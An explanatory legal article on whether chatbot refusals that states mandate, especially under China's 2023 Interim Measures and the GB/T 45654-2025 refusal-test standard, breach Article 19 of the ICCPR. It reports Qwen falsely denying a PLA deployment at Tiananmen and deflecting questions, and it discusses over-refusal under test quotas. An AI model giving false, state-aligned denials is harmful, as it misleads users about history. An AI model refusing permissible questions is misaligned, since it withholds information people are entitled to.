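# State-mandated chatbot refusals under Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights

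## Article 19 and the ways a state can make a chatbot refuse

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects freedom of opinion and expression. Article 19(3) sets out when states that have ratified or acceded to the treaty may restrict what people say, publish and read. This is now relevant to AI chatbots because some governments require chatbots to refuse certain topics, or pressure developers into making them refuse.

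Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation, asked Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about the Tiananmen killings of June 1989, when Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing. According to Rediff's *'Nothing Happened At Tiananmen Square In June 1989'*, which relays Hall's article in the *Daily Telegraph*, one of Qwen's replies referred to a military deployment, but Qwen withdrew the reference when Hall pressed the point. It then replied, "No PLA military deployment occurred at Tiananmen Square on June 4, 1989" (the PLA is the Chinese army). CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* likewise describes Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

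A refusal is any failure to give the answer or text that the user asked for. It can be open, or it can be a deflection, which changes the subject or gives a stock statement without admitting that anything is missing. Qwen's reply to Hall was a deflection, and it was also false. It may also point to a violation of international law, but that depends on facts outside the transcript: whether a state demanded the reply or Alibaba chose it, whether the model would have produced it anyway because of the texts it was trained on, whether Article 19 binds that state, and, if so, whether the state can justify its demand.

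Qwen told Hall that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, strictly regulates discussion of Tiananmen. This is only a lead, because a language model can generate a plausible but wrong account of its own rules. Comparisons across many models are better evidence. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports more refusals, shorter answers and more inaccuracies from Chinese models than from foreign ones on 145 political questions, with smaller gaps on less sensitive prompts. According to tportal's *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove*, the researchers caution that state pressure may not be the only cause, because training data also carry a country's cultural and linguistic slant.

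Chatbots also sometimes refuse requests from users far outside the state whose rules the refusals resemble. Fortune (2026) describes tests done for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers in Australia gave ten commercial models identical political prompts about ten countries. American models sometimes behaved as though authoritarian speech restrictions applied to users outside the countries that impose them, which the Board's report calls "censorship-by-proxy".

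### The text and the three-part test

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) divides Article 19 into three paragraphs. In substance they are:

1. "Everyone shall have the right to hold opinions without interference."
2. Everyone has the right to freedom of expression, which includes freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". The right covers speech, writing, print, art and any other medium the person chooses.
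3. The exercise of the rights in paragraph 2 carries special duties and responsibilities. A state may therefore restrict it, but only through restrictions that are "provided by law" and "necessary" for (a) respect of the rights or reputations of others, or (b) the protection of national security, public order (*ordre public*), public health or morals.

Paragraph 3 allows restrictions only on the rights in paragraph 2. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) confirms that the Covenant permits no restriction on holding an opinion. The Committee's independent experts monitor the ICCPR and decide individual complaints against states that accept that procedure. Paragraph 2 covers receiving information as well as imparting it, so a chatbot user who only asks questions may also have a claim.

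Lawyers treat the conditions in Article 19(3) as a three-part test.

The first part is legality. A restriction must rest on a law that the public can read and that is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. The law must also limit the discretion of the officials who apply it. A state's instruction to a chatbot company fails this part if no published law supports it, however good the instruction's purpose.

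The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim, meaning one of those listed in Article 19(3). The list is closed, so a government cannot add "social harmony" or the nation's image, though it can try to argue that a measure serving such a goal protects public order.

The last part of the test is necessity and proportionality. The state must identify a specific threat and show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". Its measure must work, be the least intrusive one that would work, and do less harm than it prevents.

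The UN Human Rights Committee places the burden of justification on the state, which must demonstrate the legal basis of a restriction (paragraph 27), the nature of the threat and the need for the action taken (paragraph 35). The Committee does not allow a "margin of appreciation", the latitude that some courts give a government to judge what its own society needs (paragraph 36). A government cannot meet the burden merely by citing national security. But the state only has to justify a restriction if there is one, so a person who blames a state for a chatbot's refusal must first produce some evidence that the state demanded it. This can be the hardest part of the case when the model's instructions are secret.

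No state ratified General Comment 34, and it does not bind states as the treaty does. Its authority comes from the Committee's role as the treaty's monitor. Coliver, an advocate writing just after the Committee had finished its work, predicted in *Article 19* that the comment would "carry strong weight before courts and tribunals", especially in the Middle East and Asia, where states lack regional human rights courts. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* relies on it as the main guide to Article 19.

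Some paragraphs of General Comment No. 34 have stronger support than others. Paragraph 35, on the direct connection between expression and threat, relies on the Human Rights Committee's decision in an individual complaint, *Shin v. Republic of Korea*. Paragraph 43, which extends Article 19(3) to websites, search engines and other systems for disseminating information, cites only the Committee's observations on Syria. The Committee wrote that paragraph in 2011, years before the public had chatbots of this kind, so applying it to them requires an argument.

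### Where a refusal arises

Several stages shape a chatbot's answer, and a refusal can be introduced at any of them. The developer, which builds the model, and the provider, which offers the chatbot to the public, are often the same company.

A language model first learns from a very large body of text. If the developer leaves out documents about an event, or if censors have already removed them from the web, the model learns little about the event and gives incomplete or wrong answers, even if nobody designed it to refuse.

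In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. Examples of declining a topic or repeating an official line will teach the model to do the same. The refusal is then part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy that other companies download includes it.

System instructions are text that the provider places before each conversation, and users usually can't see them. A provider needs only minutes to add or remove an instruction to avoid a topic, and it can use different instructions in different countries.

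Filters are separate software around the model. An input filter checks the user's question and can return a stock refusal before the model runs. An output filter checks the answer, sometimes while it is already appearing on the screen. *The answers that disappear* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) describes a test of nine models on feminism in China, in Spanish and Chinese, in which text twice appeared and then vanished. Missing training data cannot easily explain that, because the system had already produced the words. In the same test, when asked whether the social network Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them, so the information was clearly available to it.

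Whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's weights matters legally as well as technically. A provider can limit a filter to users in one country, but a refusal in the weights also affects users in states that did not demand it. If a filter would have served the state's aim, a demand to change the model itself looks hard to defend as the least intrusive means.

### How a state reaches those points

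The most visible way a state can make a chatbot refuse is through a statute or regulation that forbids certain kinds of output and leaves the company to work out how to block them. The Global Network Initiative warns that unclear prohibitions lead intermediaries to censor too aggressively, for fear of breaking the law.

Under a licensing test, a company must satisfy the regulator before the public can use its product. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed mandatory registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. A developer that expects such a test has good reason to build refusals into the model during post-training.

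A court order typically concerns particular content or a particular party, and a provider can often obey it with a filter. The order is still an act of the state. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, executive, legislative and judicial bodies at national, regional or local level can all engage the state's responsibility (paragraph 7).

Procurement conditions are less clear-cut. A government that buys a chatbot for its own offices may specify how it should answer, and a company can in principle decline the contract. The condition starts to look like a restriction when it also applies to the version everyone else uses, or when the company cannot afford to lose the government's business.

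A state can also use threats. An official may warn a company of prosecution, a ban or other trouble, perhaps in a private meeting, and the company changes its product. This can happen without any statute or order that mentions the topic. The Global Network Initiative observes that notice and due process are harder to demonstrate when a government intervenes informally. Since the state has to show the legal basis, that difficulty should count against the state.

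A mandated refusal is one that a state requires by law, order, licensing condition or coercive pressure. An anticipatory refusal is one that a company adopts without any specific demand, to avoid trouble with a government. The distinction is less clear where the law is vague and the penalties are heavy, because a company can then guess what officials want without hearing from them.

The Global Network Initiative considers state interventions at deployment easier to justify than interventions during development, but also more open to political abuse. Among measures aimed at development, it says those that mandate "specific ideologies or political perspectives" are more likely to harm human rights, citing China's mandatory risk assessments for compliance with "core socialist values".

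### Which states the Covenant binds

The dates below come from the UN Treaty Collection's status table for the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, in an edition that lists 173 parties.

| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded | Party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 18 March 1968 | 16 October 1973 | Yes |
| India | No separate signature | 10 April 1979 (accession) | Yes |
| Turkey | 15 August 2000 | 23 September 2003 | Yes |
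| United States | 5 October 1977 | 8 June 1992 | Yes |
| China | 5 October 1998 | None | No, but see Hong Kong and Macao |

Accession has the same effect as ratification. An assessor should check the current table and read the reservations, by which a state excludes or modifies part of a treaty when it joins. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that a state may be able to make a reservation to particular elements of Article 19(2), but not to the right to hold opinions or to freedom of expression as a whole.

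China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The advocacy group Human Rights in China explains that a signatory is not yet bound by a treaty's specific provisions but must act in good faith and not defeat the treaty's purpose. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rule. This limited obligation might rule out a measure intended to make the Covenant's promises meaningless, but it provides no basis in treaty law for applying the three-part test to a single chatbot refusal. Human Rights Watch (2013) saw no credible reason for the delay and noted that Beijing had repeatedly promised to ratify.

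Hong Kong is different because the Covenant already applies there. Britain had extended it to the territory, and in the Joint Declaration of 1984 Britain and China agreed to keep it in force after the handover. China confirmed this to the UN in June 1997, in a notification that *Reservations and Declarations* reproduces. *Continued Application of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a British government file, states that China takes over Britain's obligations for Hong Kong whether or not it joins the Covenant for the rest of its territory. China accepted similar responsibility for Macao in 1999. The Hong Kong government lists reports it has submitted under the treaty. Article 19(3) therefore applies directly to refusals that the Hong Kong authorities demand. The case is less clear when a user in Hong Kong meets a refusal that a mainland regulator required for mainland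 reasons.

For mainland China, critics turn to Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information in nearly the same words as the Covenant's Article 19. The Declaration is not a treaty, so it remains relevant to states that have not ratified the Covenant, and the UN uses it as a standard in its periodic reviews of every member state's human rights record. China has not rejected it, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights* counts it among three "legal instruments" on human rights. Companies also have reason to apply it, because the Global Network Initiative reads the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as taking the Declaration and the Covenants as the starting point for a company's duties.

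Using the Declaration in place of the ICCPR means applying a looser standard, because the Declaration's limitation clause, Article 29(2), allows limits for "the general welfare in a democratic society" and Article 19(3) does not. An assessor can say that a mainland Chinese mandate is inconsistent with the Declaration, or that it would fail the three-part test if China were a party to the ICCPR. It is accurate to say that China violated the ICCPR only for Hong Kong and Macao.

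### The order of assessment

An assessor with a refusal in hand can work in this order:

1. Identify the state that may be responsible, and whether the Covenant or only the Universal Declaration applies to it.
2. Ask whether the refusal interferes with a right under Article 19, and whose right it is.
3. Establish what the state demanded, from which company and by what route.
4. Establish whether the demand caused the refusal, as opposed to gaps in the training data or the company's own policy.
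5. Test legality.
6. Test the legitimate aim.
7. Test necessity and proportionality.

Whoever alleges a violation must establish the state's demand and its effect. The state must then justify the restriction under each part of the test, starting with legality. A restriction that fails any part is unlawful.

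## Whether a refusal interferes with a protected right

One mandated refusal can affect several people's rights. Suppose a student asks a chatbot how many people died when police broke up a demonstration, and the chatbot declines because a ministry ordered the provider to block the subject. The student has lost information she was looking for. If the chatbot also refuses to help with her leaflet about the demonstration, she loses help in expressing herself. The provider may also have a complaint, since the ministry has decided what the provider's product may tell people.

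The student's claim to information is the strongest of these under Article 19. It does not require the chatbot to have rights, just as a reader's right to receive a book does not require the book to have any.

### The right to seek and receive

The argument for a user who asks a question runs as follows:

1. Article 19(2) protects seeking and receiving information "of all kinds", including through "any other media" that a person chooses.
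2. A chatbot is a medium in this sense.
3. A state that orders a provider to withhold an answer stops the user from receiving it through that medium.
4. The order therefore restricts a right under Article 19(2), and the state must justify it under Article 19(3).

Hardly anyone disputes that "all kinds" is broad. The UN Human Rights Committee reads it to include political discourse, commentary on public affairs, discussion of human rights, journalism, teaching, religious discourse and even deeply offensive expression (paragraph 11). Questions about a massacre, a war or a head of state fit easily within that list.

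It takes more argument to show that a chatbot is a medium. Paragraph 12 covers "electronic and internet-based modes of expression", and under paragraph 15 states should take account of new communication technologies and ensure individuals' access to them. A government could reply that these paragraphs concern channels that carry what people have written, whereas a chatbot composes its own text. The difference is real, and the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes chatbots from search engines on this ground, because chatbots build answers statistically and often give no identifiable source. But Article 19(2) concerns how information reaches a person, and the same note describes people using generative AI to gather information and understand complex subjects. The government's reply therefore looks weak on an ordinary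 reading of "any other media".

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication 1334/2004* (2009), usually called *Mavlonov and Sa'di v. Uzbekistan*, supports the third premise. The case concerned *Oina*, a newspaper with about 3,000 subscribers and the only non-governmental Tajik-language publication in the Samarkand region of Uzbekistan. In March 2001 the regional authorities cancelled its licence, and they later refused to register it again, accusing it of inciting ethnic hostility and insulting local officials. Its editor, Rakhim Mavlonov, complained to the Committee, as did Shansiy Sa'di, whose only connection with the paper was that he read it regularly. The Committee found that the state had violated Mavlonov's right to impart information and Sa'di's right to receive it (paragraph 8.4).

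Sa'di's position is close to that of a chatbot user, because he produced nothing and complained only that the state had stopped a private supplier from giving him something to read. Uzbekistan asserted that its courts had followed domestic law but did not try to justify the refusal under Article 19(3), so the decision gives little guidance on how a well-argued defence would fare.

Two Committee members, Nigel Rodley and Rafael Rivas Posada, disagreed with the majority about Sa'di. They thought the majority's reading would make every potential recipient of suppressed information a victim, and that this part of his complaint "smacks of *actio popularis*", a suit that someone without a personal injury brings on behalf of the public. They would have relied on his rights as a member of the Tajik minority. Their objection is stronger for a chatbot with millions of users than for a newspaper with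 a few thousand subscribers.

In *Hertzberg v. Finland*, a 1982 case about broadcasting restrictions, the Human Rights Committee stressed that it examines whether an individual has suffered an actual violation and cannot review national legislation in the abstract. The passage appears in *Access to Information*, a collection of extracts from the Committee's decisions. A person who has only read about a rule on chatbots therefore has a weak complaint. Someone who asked a question, was refused and kept a dated record can at least point to a particular loss.

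### What *Toktakunov* and *Gauthier* add

The majority in *Mavlonov* called the public's right to receive information a "corollary" of the journalist's or editor's function of imparting it. A state could use that word to argue that the reader's right depends on a human who wants to communicate, and so might not extend to a chatbot's answer.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the Committee's decisions on access to information. Paragraph 18 of General Comment 34 recognises a right of access to information that public bodies hold, whatever its form, source or date. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Human Rights Case Digests* (2012) lists *Toktakunov v. Kyrgyzstan* among the merits decisions of March 2011. In that case, a legal consultant at a human rights organisation asked the Ministry of Justice for figures on death sentences. The ministry refused because the figures were secret,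 and the Committee found a violation of Article 19(2). Toktakunov had a right to seek the information even though its only holder wanted to withhold it.

*Toktakunov* is an imperfect precedent for chatbot refusals because the state itself held the figures Toktakunov requested. A chatbot user normally asks a private company for something that the company could supply if the state allowed it. But the user also asks less of the state, which would only have to stop preventing the company from answering, without searching its own files or publishing anything.

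*Toktakunov* applies more directly where a government department runs the chatbot. If a citizen asks a ministry's chatbot for official records, the ministry's duties still apply even though software handles the request. Under paragraph 19, authorities should give reasons for refusing access and provide for appeals, including when they fail to respond to a request. If the chatbot deflects the request, the user receives no reasons and may not know to appeal, because they may not realise that anything is missing.

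*Gauthier* concerned control over a place, Canada's Parliament. Robert Gauthier published the *National Capital News* in Ottawa and wanted the same access to Parliament's media facilities as other journalists. The Parliamentary Press Gallery, a private association, chose its full members, and the Speaker of the House of Commons granted access based on membership. The Gallery gave Gauthier temporary passes, which he said did not include a mail slot for press material or the right to ask questions at press conferences. He could sit in the visitors' gallery, but visitors could not take notes there.

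In *Robert W. Gauthier v. Canada* (1999), Canada argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that the Speaker had no formal or legal relationship with the Gallery, that Gauthier had failed to cooperate with it, and that anyone could watch the House of Commons live on television. The Committee nonetheless found a violation of Article 19(2) and called for an independent review of his application.

In *Gauthier*, Canada had let a private body decide who could use facilities that Parliament controlled. Most governments do not control a chatbot company's servers the way Parliament controlled its facilities, so the decision does not settle the ordinary case. It is more useful where a state decides which chatbots the public may use and leaves the detailed content choices to a company or an industry body. The state cannot then treat those choices as purely private.

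### The debate over whether model output is speech

Perhaps the most common objection is that a model's output is nobody's expression. The model has no opinions in the legal sense, its developer did not foresee the particular answer, and the user did not write it. If Article 19 protects only expression, a rule that suppresses that output might not seem to restrict any protected right.

American lawyers have debated a version of this question under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that AI programs have no rights but argue that the Constitution often protects the programs' output because of the rights of the people who create and use them. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib replies that protected speech must be somebody's speech. He argues that no one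 with constitutional rights is communicating when a model answers a question, because developers build these systems to produce almost any message and neither they nor the users have endorsed the result.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for conversations with simulated characters, after her teenage son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech.

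American law also recognises a listener's right that does not depend on the sender's status. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not have to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send the mail.

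The same approach is easier under the ICCPR because Article 19(2) includes the words "seek" and "receive" and covers information as well as ideas. A table of rainfall or a list of detainees is information whether or not its compiler meant to express anything. Even if Salib is right about who speaks, the student was still looking for information when the ministry intervened. The objection has some force against a provider that claims the output as its own speech.

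Europe has not settled the matter either. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. Its Steering Committee on Media and Information Society adopted the guidance note in December 2025. The Council of Europe says there that the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on generative AI (paragraph 39), and that it is "still debated" whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression (paragraph 40). It suggests weighing four matters:

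- whether a person directed the expression or a system produced it partly or wholly on its own;
- the design choices behind the system, the reasons for them and their effect on expression;
- the substance of the human expression involved, given that the output draws on the user's prompt and on earlier human texts;
- how far the output reflects, changes or departs from what the user intended.

These criteria help most with text that a user wants to publish as her own. They have little bearing on her interest in receiving an answer, which the note treats separately. The note warns that badly designed filters can become censorship "in the worst case" (paragraph 26), and that alignment and guardrails can unjustifiably interfere with freedom of expression (paragraph 79).

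The note is guidance, not a treaty, and it concerns Article 10, which mentions receiving and imparting information but not seeking it. Of the five states in the table of ICCPR parties above, only Turkey now belongs to the Council of Europe. An assessor can cite the note as a recent and careful view of the technology, but not as an interpretation of the ICCPR.

### Other objections to the user's claim

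A chatbot's refusal can still be a restriction when the user could find the same facts through a search engine or a library. Article 19(2) leaves the choice of medium to the individual, and paragraph 12 of General Comment No. 34 protects the means of disseminating expression as well as its forms. If a government argues that the user has other sources, the argument belongs mainly to proportionality, because those sources affect how serious the restriction is. Canada made a similar argument about television in *Gauthier*, and the Human Rights Committee still found a violation of Article 19.

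The argument also assumes the user knows to look elsewhere. After a deflection or a false denial, such as Qwen's about Tiananmen, she may stop looking. In a country that also censors the web and the press, other sources may not exist.

The user's claim does not depend on a right to a private company's service, which nobody has. Sa'di could not have forced Mavlonov to publish *Oina*, and if Mavlonov had closed the paper by choice, Sa'di would have had no complaint against Uzbekistan. Article 19 protected him against the state closing it. Similarly, a provider may withdraw its chatbot or decline to discuss politics, but it does not follow that a ministry may order the provider to do so.

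Article 19(2) does not require information to be accurate. This counts against the last objection a government might raise, that chatbots invent facts and sources and nobody has a right to receive falsehoods. In General Comment No. 34, the UN Human Rights Committee advises states to consider not penalizing untrue statements about public figures that people publish in error but without malice (paragraph 47). It adds that the Covenant does not permit a general ban on "an erroneous opinion or an incorrect interpretation of past events" (paragraph 49). The Committee wrote both paragraphs with human speakers in mind, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy.

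The state has an interest in preventing invented answers, which the Council of Europe treats as a risk to the individual's right to reliable information (paragraph 55). That interest could support a rule requiring providers to correct errors or warn users about them, which the state would then defend under Article 19(3). It cannot support a topic ban that also suppresses accurate answers, let alone a requirement that the chatbot give false ones.

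### The user who writes, and the provider

A student who asks a chatbot for help with a leaflet is exercising her freedom to impart ideas, because she chose the subject and purpose and will hand out the result under her own name. If the state requires the chatbot to refuse, it takes away a tool, but she is still free to speak and can write the leaflet without the chatbot. This makes it harder to show that the refusal interferes with her right.

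Whether a refusal interferes with a user's right depends on how much the tool matters to her. The Council of Europe notes that generative AI can help people overcome barriers of language, style and technical skill, and can particularly help people with disabilities (paragraph 48). If a user cannot easily write in the language of the authorities, a refusal to translate or draft a petition may prevent her from submitting one. A fluent writer who loses a few suggestions has a weaker claim.

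Whether a draft counts as the user's expression also depends on what she contributes. If she supplies an argument and asks the chatbot to improve its wording, the text is recognisably hers. If she only types "write something about the election", the Council of Europe's criteria weigh against treating the text as hers, at least until she adopts and publishes it. An assessor who doubts that the draft is her expression can still treat it as text she was seeking to receive.

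The provider's claim is harder to bring. The ICCPR gives rights to individuals and opens its complaints procedure to them, so a company cannot complain to the Committee in its own name. A person behind the company may be able to, as Mavlonov, the editor of *Oina*, did. But Mavlonov reviewed every issue before it came out, whereas nobody at a chatbot company reads the answers in advance. An engineer or manager would have to show that the state had suppressed something he or she wanted to communicate.

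Interference is easier to show when the state dictates the chatbot's wording. Under paragraph 10 of the Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34, freedom to express an opinion includes freedom not to express one. If a regulator makes a company's staff write an official account of a war into the chatbot's instructions, the staff have a plausible complaint about compelled expression. They may be reluctant to complain, because the same regulator can often close the business. An assessor should therefore not take a provider's silence as a sign that nobody's rights are affected.

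Article 19(2) is a safer basis for a user's claim than the absolute right to hold opinions in Article 19(1), unless the state also punishes or threatens people for their views. The Committee's examples of interference with opinion are coercion, harassment, intimidation and detention (paragraphs 9 and 10). A refusal to answer does not resemble these, although a chatbot that withholds one side of a dispute could well influence what people think.

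### When a state answers for a company's refusal

When *Oina* lost its licence, the regional Press Department also ordered every printing shop in the region not to print it. A printer who then turned Mavlonov away was a private business carrying out the state's decision. The same is true of a chatbot provider that blocks a topic because a law or an order requires it. The user can challenge that law or order itself as an act of the state, without having to prove that the provider is a public body or that its engineers are state agents.

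State ownership can also make a state responsible for a refusal. The UN Human Rights Committee says that a state may in some circumstances be responsible for the acts of "semi-State entities" (paragraph 7), citing *Hertzberg*, which involved Finland's national broadcasting company. A chatbot from a company that the government owns or controls might be covered even if no ministry issued an order about the topic.

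A private company does not violate the ICCPR if it decides, without any government demand, that its chatbot will refuse a topic, because the ICCPR binds states. For example, a provider might keep its chatbot from discussing elections because mistakes would embarrass the company. That decision may deserve protection, and a state that ordered the chatbot to answer would have to justify that order too.

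Even in such a case, paragraph 7 requires the state to protect people from private acts that impair freedom of expression, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. Paragraph 7 cites *Gauthier* and paragraph 8 of General Comment 31, the Committee's 2004 statement on states' general obligations. Under paragraph 8, the Covenant does not directly bind private parties, but a state can violate it by failing to take appropriate measures, or to exercise due diligence, against the harm they cause.

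The argument that a state has breached this duty is weak if one chatbot among many avoids one subject. It is stronger if a single company controls most people's access to information, or if a provider discriminates against a minority and the state offers no remedy. On remedies, the Council of Europe goes further than the Committee. It asks states to ensure access to justice where the design or use of generative AI unduly restricts expression, and to help people obtain evidence of how that happened (paragraph 107).

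If officials hint, complain or threaten without ordering a refusal, the state's responsibility depends on whether the pressure was coercive. The company's stated reason is not enough to decide this, because a provider may describe a refusal as its own safety policy on a ministry's instructions, or blame a law that never required the refusal.

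## How China's rules produce refusals

China publishes its main rules on generative AI, so an assessor can read much of what the state demands without relying on a company's explanation. A 2023 regulation imposes a general duty to uphold official values. A national standard turns that duty into keyword lists and test questions, and a filing procedure lets regulators test a chatbot before the public can use it. Neither the regulation nor the standard names Tiananmen or any other event, so each developer has to work out which subjects the rules cover and satisfy the regulator that its interpretation is sound.

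### The 2023 Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, effective 15 August. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to a company or university that builds or uses a model without offering it to that public.

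Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. Nobody could test a model against that list as it stands. The same paragraph is more specific about what a service must not generate:

- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system;
- content that endangers national security and interests or harms the national image;
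- incitement to separatism, and content that undermines national unity and social stability;
- promotion of terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination;
- violent, obscene or pornographic content;
- false and harmful information.

The Chinese sentence ends by referring to content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, and it can be read in two ways. One English translation of the *Interim Measures* presents the categories as examples of content that other laws already ban. If that is right, a chatbot is barred from harming the national image only in ways that another law forbids, and the provider has to find that law. On the wider reading, each category is a separate ban. The difference bears on the legality part of the three-part test.

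Other articles give the provider reasons to act on the list. Article 9 holds it responsible for its service's output as a producer of online content, so it can't defend itself by saying that the model wrote the answer. Article 14 requires a provider that finds unlawful content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. Adding only a filter may therefore not satisfy Article 14.

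Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. This category is broad enough to cover most general-purpose chatbots. The procedure predates public chatbots. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, trace the same duties to rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022.

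Article 20 covers services provided to the mainland public from outside the mainland. If such a service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration notifies other bodies, which take technical or other measures against it, such as blocking. The article doesn't order foreign companies to refuse particular questions, but they must follow the Chinese rules or lose access to Chinese users. If a company adds refusals in the hope of entering the market, those refusals may be anticipatory rather than mandated.

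The penalties in the final text are milder than those in the April 2023 draft. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* puts the draft's maximum fine at 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the government dropped the fines, and where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities first seek a correction from the provider. If the provider refuses or the breach is serious, they order it to suspend the service, which would harm a large company far more than the draft's fine.

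### The standard's keywords and questions

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, sets requirements that developers can measure. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. State laboratories, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies whose models it covers, including DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, helped draft it.

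Appendix A lists 31 risks. Eight, including "harming the national image", concern "socialist core values" and closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance. The keyword library and the refusal tests only have to cover the 17 risks on values and discrimination.

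Appendix B then describes four collections that a developer should build. The names "must-refuse" and "must-answer" are shorthand for the standard's longer titles.

| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum for each category | Update | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each values risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly | None of its own; used to screen data and text |
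| Content question bank | 2,000 questions | 50 for each of the 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly | At least 1,000 questions; at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Must-refuse bank | 500 questions | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly | At least 300 questions; at least 95% refused |
| Must-answer bank | 500 questions | 20 for each listed subject | Monthly | At least 300 questions; at most 5% refused |

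The category minimums add up to 2,500 keywords and 340 must-refuse questions, well below the required totals of 10,000 and 500. The developer therefore chooses the subjects of at least 7,500 keywords and 160 questions. One of the eight values risks is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which also needs at least 200 keywords and 20 questions. Because the keywords are updated weekly and the questions monthly, both lists can cover recent events, and a new event could be on the keyword list within a week.

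The standard affects every stage at which a refusal can arise. Before collecting text from a website or dataset, the developer samples it. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the developer must not use any of that source, including its accurate and harmless material. The developer also filters the text it has collected. During post-training, it can use the test questions and labelled examples to adjust the model. Once the service is open, keyword lists and classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories) check what users type.

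The standard also requires providers to announce that they will suspend service to users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information, or who do so too many times in a day. This gives users a reason not to ask about subjects they suspect are forbidden.

The 90% test applies to the model's raw output, before any other processing. A developer therefore can't make a failing model pass by adding an output filter, even one that catches every forbidden sentence. This pushes the developer to change the model's weights, which other companies may then download and use abroad.

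As written, though, the Chinese rules don't require chatbots to refuse anyone outside the mainland. The Interim Measures cover services to the public *jingnei*, "inside the borders". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, notes that this word excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. When a mainland model refuses a request from a user in Hong Kong or Macao, where the ICCPR applies, the refusal may result from a rule that was not meant to apply there.

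### What a model must refuse and what it must answer

Under the standard's basic rule on refusals, clause 5.2(d), a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" and those that "obviously induce the generation of illegal and unhealthy information". The clause adds that "all other questions shall be answered."

The word "obviously" appears twice in the rule. Refusing questions that the rule allows, known as over-refusal, violates its last part, so a cautious developer can't simply block every question that mentions politics.

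If a tester draws 300 questions from the must-refuse bank, the model has to refuse at least 285 of them. It may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions drawn from the must-answer bank. People, not software, judge the replies.

A developer has good reason to aim above 95% on the must-refuse questions, because the result depends partly on which questions are sampled. If a model refuses exactly 95% of such questions in the long run, a random sample of 300 will include the 285 refusals needed to pass only about 57% of the time. If the long-run rate is 97%, the chance of passing rises to about 98%. Training for this margin will probably also make the model refuse more questions that it should answer, and the test allows up to 15 such mistakes.

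The must-answer bank covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", people whom the state honours for dying in its service. It also covers gender, age, occupation and health. A wrong answer on most of these subjects could get a provider into trouble, so a model has to answer some questions on a subject and refuse others. For example, it might have to explain how the National People's Congress works but refuse to explain how to organise against it.

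This gives users limited protection because the developer writes the questions, and the standard does not require it to include difficult ones. Twenty questions about dynasties and archaeology would apparently satisfy the minimum for history. The test also counts refusals without measuring how complete the answers are. A reply that repeats an official account of a protest does not count as a refusal, and it can also pass the content test if it includes none of the 31 risks.

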